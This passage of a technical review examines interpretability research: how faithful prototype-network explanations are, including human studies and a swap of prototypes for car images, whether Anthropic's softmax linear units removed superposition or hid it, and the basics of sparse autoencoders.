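The other experiment tested whether image patches that look the same to people get similar scores. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEGs, which discards detail and leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. They then found the highest-scoring prototype for compressed test photographs of these species and showed the network the uncompressed versions. In their examples, the scores dropped sharply although the two versions look almost identical. Scores dropped more for some prototypes than for others, so the highest-scoring prototypes often differed between the two versions.

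The accuracy figures below, given as the percentage of test photographs classified correctly, show how much the networks had come to depend on the artefacts.

| Backbone | Ordinary training, clean test | Half the species compressed in training, same compression in test | Half the species compressed in training, clean test | Random compression in training, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
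| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

When the test photographs included the compression, accuracy was higher than after ordinary training, probably because the artefacts showed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Removing the compression lowered overall accuracy by 31 to 36 points. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire loss came from the compressed half, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points.

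This experiment is harder to dismiss than the one with noise because nobody searched for a change that would break the network. Ordinary data collection could produce the same pattern, for example if one hospital supplied the scans of healthy patients and another the scans of sick ones. An ordinary network would probably learn the same shortcut, so the shortcut alone is no criticism of prototypes. But the reason to use a prototype network is that a person can see what it relies on. Here the person would see a head matched with a head, which looks like a good reason, and the explanation would not show the artefacts that had a large effect on the score. This failure is therefore harder to notice than the moved head, which looks obviously wrong.

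The set-up was extreme, with heavy compression that exactly matched half of the labels. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrated the fall in similarity with examples and did not report an average over the test set. The accuracy figures, however, cover the whole test set and are consistent with the examples.

Hoffmann and colleagues' remedy was to compress each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species. This made the scores much steadier, though not fully stable. ResNet-34 lost about 2 points compared with ordinary training, and the other backbones lost almost nothing. The remedy works only if the developer already knows which artefact to vary, and a developer who knew that would need the explanation less. Hoffmann and colleagues described their results as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

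### What people make of the matches

None of these experiments involved people other than the researchers. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. Two came from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one of them is present in the photograph. The other two were heat maps. Grad-CAM draws one for an ordinary network after training. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions, so its heat map shows that evidence directly.

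The workers performed two main tasks on bird photographs. In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species' names so that the workers had to rely on the explanations.

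| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species chosen from four, when the model was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. The Grad-CAM row is a baseline for judging any interpretability gain, since it shows how people do with an ordinary network and a simple heat map. Workers chose the right species more often with that heat map than with ProtoPNet's matches, although they believed fewer wrong predictions with ProtoPNet. The comparison is imperfect because each method explained a different model, and Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's explanations considerably, leaving out the weights and showing mainly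 the pairs of matched image parts. When Grad-CAM's model was wrong, workers choosing among the four heat maps were right 26.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run that version of the task for the prototype networks.

The workers also rated how similar the two pictures in each match were, which tests the claim about resemblance directly. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that people can learn almost nothing about visible resemblance from ProtoTree's scores. The correlation may be low because the scores hardly vary. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, reproduces a ProtoTree example in which the scores range only from 0.960 to 0.993, although some of the matches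 look poor. If most scores were that close together, they could not have tracked the ratings well. Even then, the scores would not be much help to the person reading them, because good and bad matches would score almost the same.

The ProtoPNet result is much less certain than the ProtoTree one. Kim and colleagues found rank correlations, which compare orderings, of −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task. They concluded that there was "no significant negative correlation" and hence a gap between people and the model, which implies that a negative correlation would mean agreement. They did not explain why, but they probably numbered the prototypes from most to least similar, so agreement would pair high human ratings with low rank numbers.

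Both p-values are what a rank correlation over ten points would give, and ProtoPNet shows ten prototypes per species. With ten points, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.65 in size to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. A value of −0.52 is compatible with anything from strong agreement (around −0.87) to slight disagreement (around 0.16). If the figures do rest on ten points, the ProtoPNet result leans towards agreement with people, but the sample is too small to establish either agreement or disagreement. Elhadri and colleagues cite the study as revealing a clear misalignment between people and prototype networks. That description fits the ProtoTree result better than the ProtoPNet one.

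Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before the workers preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Workers would therefore give up more accuracy than ProtoPNet requires, in exchange for explanations that often failed to show them when a model was wrong.

### Recognising birds by parts of cars

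A person who looks at a prototype assumes that the picture shows what the network detects. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested this assumption by changing the pictures in ProtoViT, a newer prototype network with a transformer backbone. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT ends its first stage of training by projecting each prototype onto a piece of a training photograph.

They trained ProtoViT on the CUB birds, replaced each stored prototype with the piece from a collection of car photographs whose vector was most similar, and continued training. They also tried pieces of birds from 13 species that are not in CUB, and a cruder method that used car photographs in the projection stage. The table gives accuracy on the CUB test photographs.

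| Backbone | CUB prototypes | Pieces of other bird species | Pieces of cars | Pieces of cars, cruder method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |

With the two most accurate of the three backbones, the network lost 1.5 to 2.5 points of accuracy when it classified birds by comparing them with cars instead of other birds. With CaiT-XXS-24, it did equally well with either. In one explanation, the network matched the eye of a least auklet with a car's headlight and scored the pair 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings with black car doors, and blue feathers with blue paintwork.

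An attacker with full access to the network did this on purpose, so it is not evidence that ordinary prototype networks store irrelevant pictures. It does show that a network can be accurate without relevant ones. The network compares vectors, not pictures, so if a piece of a car has nearly the same vector as the original prototype, the scores will be nearly the same too. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves confident, correct predictions unchanged if it moves the prototypes only a short distance. The proof's conditions only concern distances between vectors, so a piece of a car with a close enough vector would also satisfy them.

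The final weights can also compensate for poor prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek found that accuracy fell as they replaced a larger share of the prototypes, and that retraining the last layer affected how much accuracy the network kept. A list of 2,000 similarity scores describes a photograph in detail even if the reference points are strange. Similarly, meaningless concepts supported accuracy well above chance in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment. Comparing ordinary prototypes with randomly chosen vectors would show how much a prototype network's accuracy depends on good prototypes.

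These results show that people cannot read how ProtoPNet judges similarity. Anyone can check the final layer, which is a short sum. But whether a wing is near a prototype depends on the backbone, which is as opaque as any other deep network, so the complexity has only moved there. Hoffmann and colleagues made the same point when they noted that a person who disagreed with a match would have to interpret the backbone's vectors to find out why the model made it.

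### ProtoPool and PIP-Net

ProtoPNet's fixed ten prototypes per class produce many near-duplicates, because related species share the same kind of wing or beak. ProtoPool, a later design, lets classes share a common pool of prototypes. It also subtracts a prototype's average score over the image from its highest score, so a prototype that responds everywhere counts for little. PIP-Net, another later design, stores no prototype vectors. It is trained to give corresponding parts of two altered versions of each image the same response, and people interpret each prototype by looking at the image parts that activate it most strongly. Because PIP-Net has no projection stage, it is not vulnerable to the substitution that Baniecki and Biecek carried out on ProtoViT.

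Elhadri and colleagues concluded from their survey that neither design had closed the gap between the similarity a network computes and the similarity a person sees. Single ProtoPool prototypes for a brown thrasher, a North American songbird, remained ambiguous. Showing several examples of each prototype made the visual pattern clearer, but people still had to guess what it meant. PIP-Net's prototypes agreed better with human intuition but did not show whether the match was based on colour, shape or texture. On photographs of skin lesions, PIP-Net learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. This counts partly in PIP-Net's favour, because the prototype's picture revealed the shortcut, whereas ProtoPNet's had hidden the compression artefacts.

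PIP-Net is also meant to abstain when nothing in an image matches its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this. When they gave photographs of birds to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, the models treated about 65 per cent of the photographs as familiar kinds of image and never abstained.

Many of the numbers used to compare these designs are proxy measures. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied 22 of them, including 13 new ones, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using images of birds, cars and animals, some with unfamiliar backgrounds. A typical proxy is purity, the share of a prototype's image parts that overlap the same annotated part of the object. A prototype that always lands on heads would have perfect purity even if it recognised them by compression artefacts. Elhadri and colleagues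 found no consensus on how to evaluate these explanations, and noted that researchers rarely test them with specialists because of the cost. Of the 53 papers in their survey, 45 propose or apply methods and only 3 analyse existing ones.

### Smaller regions, cleaner prototypes and deletion

One way to make the heat map more reliable is to let each cell's vector depend only on a small patch of the image, so that a rectangle around the patch contains everything that influenced the vector. BagNet works this way, and Proto-BagNets combine prototypes with such a backbone. This shows where a match is but not what it means, since small patches also contain artefacts and colours. Results from related designs suggest that the restriction may also have drawbacks. Saralajew and colleagues' concept models lost much of their species accuracy when each score could depend only on a small patch, and the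 workers in the HIVE studies did not do especially well with BagNet's heat maps.

Other repairs are meant to make each prototype represent one thing. If a prototype responds to both a red crown and a red berry, a person cannot approve or reject it as a whole until someone separates the two, as with a polysemantic neuron. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so a person can at least tell whether colour was involved in a match, though shape and texture remain unexplained.

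In a third approach, ProtoPDebug, a user flags misleading prototypes and the developer retrains the network with a penalty for learning them again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall when useful features do not match human intuition, and that a mistaken or malicious user can damage the model.

Retraining is also slow, and it doesn't always remove the problem. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it with a tool called Proto-RSet. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. Finding every good ProtoPNet is infeasible, so Donnelly and colleagues keep the backbone and the prototypes fixed and vary only the final weights. Near its minimum, the training loss L is then approximately

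L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where w is a list of weights, w* is the best list, and the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All the lists whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. Deleting a prototype means setting its weight to zero, so the tool checks whether any point in the ellipsoid has a zero there. If none does, the tool reports that the prototype cannot go without breaking the limit.

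Suppose two prototypes respond to much the same thing and both have a best weight of 1. Changing their weights by a and b raises the loss by (a + b)² + 0.01(a − b)². Deleting the first prototype makes a = −1. If the second weight stays at 1, the loss rises by 1.01. If it increases to almost 2, the loss rises by only about 0.04. If the loss can rise by at most 0.1, the first prototype can be deleted only if the second's weight increases to compensate. In one real example, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different from it.

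Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs with six backbones. Building the set always took less than 20 minutes, and test accuracy held steady as they deleted up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. Accuracy fell with ProtoPDebug and two simpler methods, but it also held steady when they just deleted the prototypes and refitted the remaining weights. Proto-RSet is therefore not needed to maintain accuracy, although it warns the user when a deletion would do too much harm.

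Deleting many prototypes at random does no harm, which helps anyone who wants to clean up a model. It also means that many different sets of prototypes support nearly the same predictions, so the few matches shown for a particular bird are one of several explanations the same backbone could supply. Because the backbone stays fixed, the remaining prototypes still measure similarity in the same way. A user can remove a prototype that shows a coloured patch or a piece of sky, but would have no reason to remove one that shows a bird's head, even if it responds to how the file was compressed.

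## Did softmax linear units remove superposition or hide it?

A prototype network adds a readable last step to a backbone that stays opaque. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) describes an attempt by a team at the AI company Anthropic to make the inside of transformer language models easier to read. Between its attention layers, a transformer has MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons with an activation function. The team had already worked out how some very small transformers without MLP layers operate, but could not do the same for MLP layers because so many of the neurons were polysemantic. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

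One response to superposition is to train a model as usual and then search for the directions that represent its features, as sparse autoencoders do. The team instead tried to train models with less superposition, because they expected that to be easier than finding the directions afterwards. They also wanted the new models to predict text as well as ordinary ones. They pointed out that anyone can get an interpretable model by giving up enough performance, for instance by replacing the network with a linear regression.

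### How SoLU favours features on single neurons

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which multiplies each neuron's total x by approximately sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for large totals and close to 0 for very negative ones. A total of 4 therefore passes through almost unchanged, and a total of −4 becomes nearly 0. Each neuron's output depends only on its own total. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

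SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals, and each neuron's output is its total multiplied by its share. The shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. If four neurons have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's share is 54.6 / 57.6 = 0.948 (e⁴ is about 54.6), and its output is 3.79. If the totals are 4, 1, 4 and 1, the two neurons with totals of 4 get a share of 0.48 each and output 1.9. The other two get a share of about 0.02 each, so their values drop from 1 to 0.02.

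This competition shrinks the output of a feature that is spread over several neurons. Take a feature whose totals have length 4, where length is the square root of the sum of the squares. If the feature is all on one neuron, the output has length 3.79. If two neurons share it equally, each has a total of 2.83 and an output of 1.34, and the output's length falls to 1.89. If four neurons share it equally, each has a total of 2 and an output of 0.5, and the length is 1.

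Larger weights in a later layer cannot reliably undo this shrinkage, because the weights are fixed while the amount of shrinkage depends on which other neurons are active for a given input. Training should therefore move the most useful features onto neurons of their own.

### The layer norm that restored performance

Early experiments suggested that SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed much worse. They matched ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the larger ones lost more. The team considered this exactly what they would expect from superposition, since a network that can no longer pack extra features into its neurons can represent fewer features.

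They then added a layer norm after SoLU, and the loss of performance disappeared. They trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in the activation function and the extra layer norm. Each SoLU model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. On other tests, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at the trivia questions in TriviaQA, with no consistent pattern overall. The team had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance.

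They had added the layer norm hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from its ability to enlarge patterns that SoLU had shrunk. Layer norm can do this because it recentres a layer's values and rescales them to a standard size. The table shows the effect for four neurons, leaving out layer norm's learned scale and shift.

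| Totals | After SoLU | After layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 4, 1, 0, 0 | 3.68, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.56, −0.59, −0.59 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.48, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first row, one neuron represents a feature alone, and in the second, two neurons share a weaker feature. After SoLU, the second row's activation vector has a length of 0.52, about one-seventh that of the first. Layer norm then gives both vectors a length of 2, so the next layer receives the shared feature at full size. Layer norm restores every feature except one that raises all neurons equally, because subtracting the mean reduces those activations to zero.

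The last two rows show that a weak neuron matters when the first neuron is silent. The second neuron has a total of 1 in both rows. When the first neuron is strongly active, the second is only 0.03 above the silent neurons after layer norm. When the first is silent, the second is 2.31 above them, about 80 times as much. That is as strong a signal as the first neuron gives with a total of 4, although the second neuron's SoLU output is only 0.48, compared with 3.79 for the first.

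From this behaviour, the team proposed that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate the layer whenever one of them is present. Features spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no dominant feature is active, and layer norm then restores their size. Anyone reading the SoLU outputs, as the team did, sees the first tier clearly and the second only as faint activity.

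### The softmax cancels out

The algebra goes further than the examples. Call the sum of all the exponentials S. SoLU gives neuron i the value xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / S, and S is the same for every neuron in the layer. Dividing all the values by S also divides their mean m and standard deviation s by S. Layer norm therefore gives

(xᵢ exp(xᵢ)/S − m/S) / (s/S) = (xᵢ exp(xᵢ) − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the values x exp(x). S has vanished, so

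LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x)).

A model that used the simpler function x × exp(x) followed by a layer norm would train the same way and produce the same text as a SoLU model. *Softmax Linear Units* mentions that one could train the simpler model and switch to SoLU afterwards to save a little computation. The softmax denominator, through which the neurons compete, changes only the activations that a researcher reads before the layer norm.

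Some preference for strong neurons remains, because x × exp(x) grows so fast. A total of 4 gives 218 and a total of 1 gives 2.7, so a strong neuron still far outweighs a weak one in the same layer. The layer norm removes the penalty on a pattern that is weak throughout the layer, so the preference for single neurons applies mainly when features compete. Two models that compute the same thing could also get different interpretability ratings, depending on whether raters look at x × exp(x) or at SoLU(x), because dividing by S changes which texts count as a neuron's strongest examples.

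### What the blinded raters saw

The main evidence for an interpretability gain came from three team members, who rated neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they rated 60 randomly chosen neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the words shaded by how strongly it fired. The rater spent one or two minutes looking for a common theme and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings.

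In the models with up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. At 64 layers it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. Whether these differences mean much depends on how far samples of 60 vary by chance, which the standard error measures. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each from 60 neurons, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60).

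Both comparisons have a standard error of about 8.8 percentage points.

| Comparison | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model size up to 40 layers | about 21 of 60 | about 36 of 60 | 2.8 |
| All four sizes up to 40 layers together | about 84 of 240 | about 144 of 240 | 5.7 |
| 64 layers | 20 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 0.9 |

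Chance would rarely produce the gap seen in a single smaller model, and it is very unlikely to produce the same gap at four sizes. At 64 layers the two models differ by only five neurons, about what chance would produce if they were equally interpretable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from −9 to +26 percentage points, which includes both no gain and, just barely, the full gain of the smaller models.

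The team described a sharp change at around 50 billion parameters, but the ratings do not establish one. The gain at 64 layers was about 17 points smaller than at the other sizes, which is only 1.7 standard errors. The team suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas that a rater cannot recognise in two minutes, or that something about very deep models may weaken the effect of SoLU. Rating a few hundred more neurons from the largest pair would have settled whether there was a change, and at two minutes each would have taken a day or two.

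To test the source of the gain, the team also rated a 16-layer model with the extra layer norm and the ordinary activation function. The interpretable share of its neurons was about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's. This suggests that half of the gain came from the layer norm rather than the softmax, but with 60 neurons the result is only about 1.4 standard errors from either end, so the split is uncertain. The ratings did not include a model with SoLU and no layer norm, which would have shown how many interpretable neurons the team lost by adding the layer norm to recover performance.

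Blinding kept the raters from favouring their own design, but the task was still a limited test of meaning because they saw only passages on which a neuron fired. If a neuron fires on some mentions of apples but not others, all of its strongest examples will mention apples, and a rater will label it an apple neuron. The team acknowledged this, and also that a neuron with a subtle but consistent meaning might fail a two-minute inspection. The raters also disagreed somewhat. One found about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40 and 60 per cent. The team thought the first rater had been less willing to ignore weak activations, but hesitated to conclude that a stricter standard would show a larger gain.

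### Weak activations before and after layer norm

To test whether the layer norm was bringing hidden features back, the team collected texts that activated a neuron at many strengths and compared the neuron's values before and after the layer norm. They looked at a variety of neurons, and their impression was that those with an apparent meaning responded to many more unrelated texts after the layer norm. The difference was greatest among texts that activated the neuron only slightly.

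One team member then checked this more carefully on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples, taken from before and after the layer norm, by whether they fitted this meaning. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the layer norm than before it. He knew which examples came from before the layer norm and which from after, so the team warned that the result might be biased, though they found the effect too striking to doubt.

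The check covers one neuron, and its only judge expected the result he found. The result is still some evidence because it matches the arithmetic. When no strong feature is present, SoLU makes every value small, and layer norm then enlarges them all, including any slight response of the "left/right" neuron to something else.

That prediction would also hold if the enlarged values were useless noise. Concluding that the model had hidden features there requires evidence that later layers use them. The team's evidence was that performance returned when they added the layer norm. They called this circumstantial. Layer norms often help training for other reasons, which is why the team had tried one in the first place. A more direct test would set the weak activations in a finished model to zero and measure how much worse it predicted text. A large drop in performance would mean that the model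 relies on them.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) cut two language models at the same depth and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a small linear layer, the only part they trained. If the late layers can use the early layers' output, the combined model should predict text almost as well as the originals. They used small SoLU and GeLU models with three and four layers that another researcher had trained.

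Brown and colleagues found that, at every depth they tried, early SoLU layers joined to late GeLU layers did worse than early GeLU layers joined to late SoLU layers. In control runs, a SoLU model joined to itself did better than a GeLU model joined to itself, so a joining layer seems, if anything, easier to train on SoLU models. Both mixed combinations did worse than the GeLU control, which suggests that training the joining layer does not fully explain the penalties. They inferred that GeLU layers may hold strictly more useful information, and conjectured that SoLU in effect reduces a layer's capacity.

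If that is right, SoLU removed some of the information and hid some. But a linear joining layer can only stretch, rotate and combine the values it receives. The test therefore cannot distinguish missing information from information in a form that the layer cannot unpack, and the two-tier account would suggest the second. The models were also tiny, with 9.4 and 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues did not claim that the result extends to large ones.

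### Why the team still called it a gain

The Anthropic team disclosed the problem with layer norm in the summary at the start of *Softmax Linear Units*. They called SoLU a "double-edged sword" because it made some features easy to read but probably made others, which were already hard to read, even harder. They still considered it a net win, mainly on practical grounds.

Their strongest reason was progress on layers where they had previously made almost none. Despite considerable effort, they had understood very little about the first MLP layer of any ordinary transformer. In SoLU models, they easily found early neurons that join the pieces of a split word, such as one that fires on the "ing" of "Trending" after the piece "Trend". Three other neurons respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Late neurons often break words back into pieces. One fires on "st"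 and makes "rag" more likely next, which helps the model write "stragglers". Neurons in the middle layers tend to respond to more abstract things, such as numbers that count people.

The team could also check some of these readings against the neurons' output weights in a one-layer model. There, a neuron's only effect is to raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens, roughly in proportion to its activation. One neuron seemed to fire on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of mixed letters and digits. As expected, its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of ordinary English words. This evidence does not depend on a rater's impression of highlighted text, but it is available only for that small model, and the team did not search ordinary models for similar neurons with the same care.

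*Softmax Linear Units* reports that two models with nearly equal performance differed greatly in how many of their neurons a person could label, and takes this as encouragement to look for other designs that are easier to interpret. It also treats the performance lost by suppressing superposition, and recovered by adding layer norm, as moderate evidence that superposition exists.

The case against a net gain is that SoLU could mislead people about how much of the model they understand. The team warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU outputs could miss the hidden features and wrongly believe they had understood everything. In an ordinary network, that person could at least see that a neuron was unreadable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, lists false confidence from partial understanding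 among the risks that such research poses to AI safety.

Someone who wants examples of what a language model can represent loses little if SoLU hides some features, because each readable neuron provides one. Someone who wants to rule out that a model represents something dangerous also has to account for the weak activations, and SoLU may have made that harder. The team did not claim that SoLU was suitable for this second task. They wrote that even if every neuron in a large model were readable, nobody could combine millions of labels into an overall understanding without some way to summarise them.

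### What the strongest activations leave out

The team later added a note to the paper saying they had lost much of their confidence in the rating method. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. The team had hoped this would usually indicate whether it has one meaning in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least once designers optimise for strong activations with a single meaning. They concluded that the measure was probably not a good guide for architecture experiments.

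SoLU favours neurons that fire much more strongly than their neighbours. The raters judged each neuron by the passages on which it fired most strongly, so the evaluation focused on the same behaviour that SoLU encourages. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on base64 and at 1 to 3 on recipes, dates and legal text, and that base64 is common enough to fill all 20 passages. Every rater will label it a base64 neuron. If training strengthens the base64 response and leaves the other three unchanged, the neuron will pass the test more easily but remain just as polysemantic.

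*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic paper with several of the same authors, changed the procedure to avoid this weakness. The researchers divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, and a blinded annotator judged whether samples from each interval fitted the meaning suggested by the whole range. In the ordinary one-layer transformer they studied, the median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. They did not apply the procedure to SoLU models, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 35 to 60 per cent would have remained under it.

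They wrote that SoLU may make some neurons more interpretable while making others even less interpretable than before, and they did not repeat the original claim of a net gain. They expected this to happen in any network that performs better with more features than neurons, because pressure to separate some features will lead it to tangle others more tightly. They cited Mahinpei and colleagues' work on concept models as another example.

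### One active neuron can still have several meanings

Making activations so sparse that the layer norm has no weak ones to enlarge does not ensure that each neuron represents a single feature. Bricken and colleagues reported that they had spent considerable time on this approach, and had gone as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Features cannot overlap in such a model, so there is no superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

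They explained this with a small example. Each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a correct prediction made with probability 1 has a loss of 0 and an even guess among three words has a loss of ln 3, about 1.10.

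Suppose first that the neuron responds only to A. When it is on, the model predicts A's word with certainty and the loss is 0. When it is off, the model assigns equal probability to the other three words, so the loss is ln 3. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82.

Now suppose that the neuron responds to both A and B. When it is on, the model gives A's word and B's word a probability of one half each. When it is off, the model does the same for C's and D's words. The loss is always ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, although the neuron with one meaning would be easier to interpret.

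By the same arithmetic, the preference seems to grow when features greatly outnumber neurons. Suppose there are 100 equally common features and ten neurons, with exactly one neuron on at a time. If each neuron covers ten features, the loss is ln 10 = 2.30. If nine neurons cover one feature each and the tenth covers the remaining 91, the loss is 0.91 × ln 91 = 4.10. With 100 neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be 0. The argument therefore depends on a shortage of neurons, which is also when superposition would be useful.

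The result also depends on the loss function. If the model instead minimised the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the two arrangements in the four-feature example would tie, with an average loss of 0.5 each. Bricken and colleagues noted that squared error does not necessarily create the problem, but language models do not train on it. They concluded that changing the architecture cannot make every neuron in a language model respond to only one thing, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which train with squared error on the activations of an already trained model.

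This argument about what training tends to produce is backed by their own experiments, but it does not prove that sparse activations never help. A network with fewer active neurons may still have many more interpretable neurons than an ordinary network. The argument does undercut the inference behind SoLU that removing superposition would give each neuron a single meaning.

### Later designs and ordinary neurons

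*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also takes an architectural approach, using a TopK activation function that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Layer norm can enlarge a small value but cannot restore one that is exactly zero, so weak activations cannot return through layer norm as they did in SoLU models.

Its evaluation replaced human raters with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most, then used only that description to decide which of 20 new texts activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy averaged 86.6 per cent, 43 per cent higher than for an ordinary transformer with the same loss, so the ordinary model scored about 61 per cent, not far above guessing.

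This test is better than the SoLU rating in one respect, because it includes texts that don't activate the neuron, so overly broad descriptions score lower. But the evaluation sampled active texts in proportion to activation strength, so a text that activates the neuron at strength 10 is ten times as likely to appear as one that activates it at strength 1. If the neuron's additional meanings show up mainly in weak activations, as they did for the "left/right" neuron after layer norm, they will have little effect on the score. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises.

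SoLU transformers are uncommon, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which considers this a limitation of a 2023 method that relied on them. The method builds a graph of the word sequences that activate each neuron. It explained many more neurons than earlier work but failed on the more complex neurons in the later layers of large models.

The premise that ordinary neurons are nearly useless for interpretation has also weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In another task, small groups of neurons represented an intermediate step of reasoning, such as the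 state in which a city lies, and altering them could change the model's answer. These results do not show that ordinary neurons have single meanings, because a small group can have a clear role even if each neuron in it also responds to other things in other texts. But they suggest that some of the understanding SoLU was meant to provide is available without changing the network.

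## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random ones?

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo superposition in a trained model, whereas SoLU was meant to prevent it. The autoencoder rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction is one of the model's features. Early autoencoders on small transformers learned directions that respond to DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers have since trained autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

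### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

An autoencoder has two halves. From a list of activations x, the encoder computes a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training sets the weights W, the constants b and c, and the directions d₁ to dₘ, while f is an activation function such as ReLU. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent fires when its entry is above zero, and its direction is what it then adds to the approximation. In the original design, training minimises

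‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes firing costly, so the autoencoder learns to use few latents for each input, and λ sets the cost.

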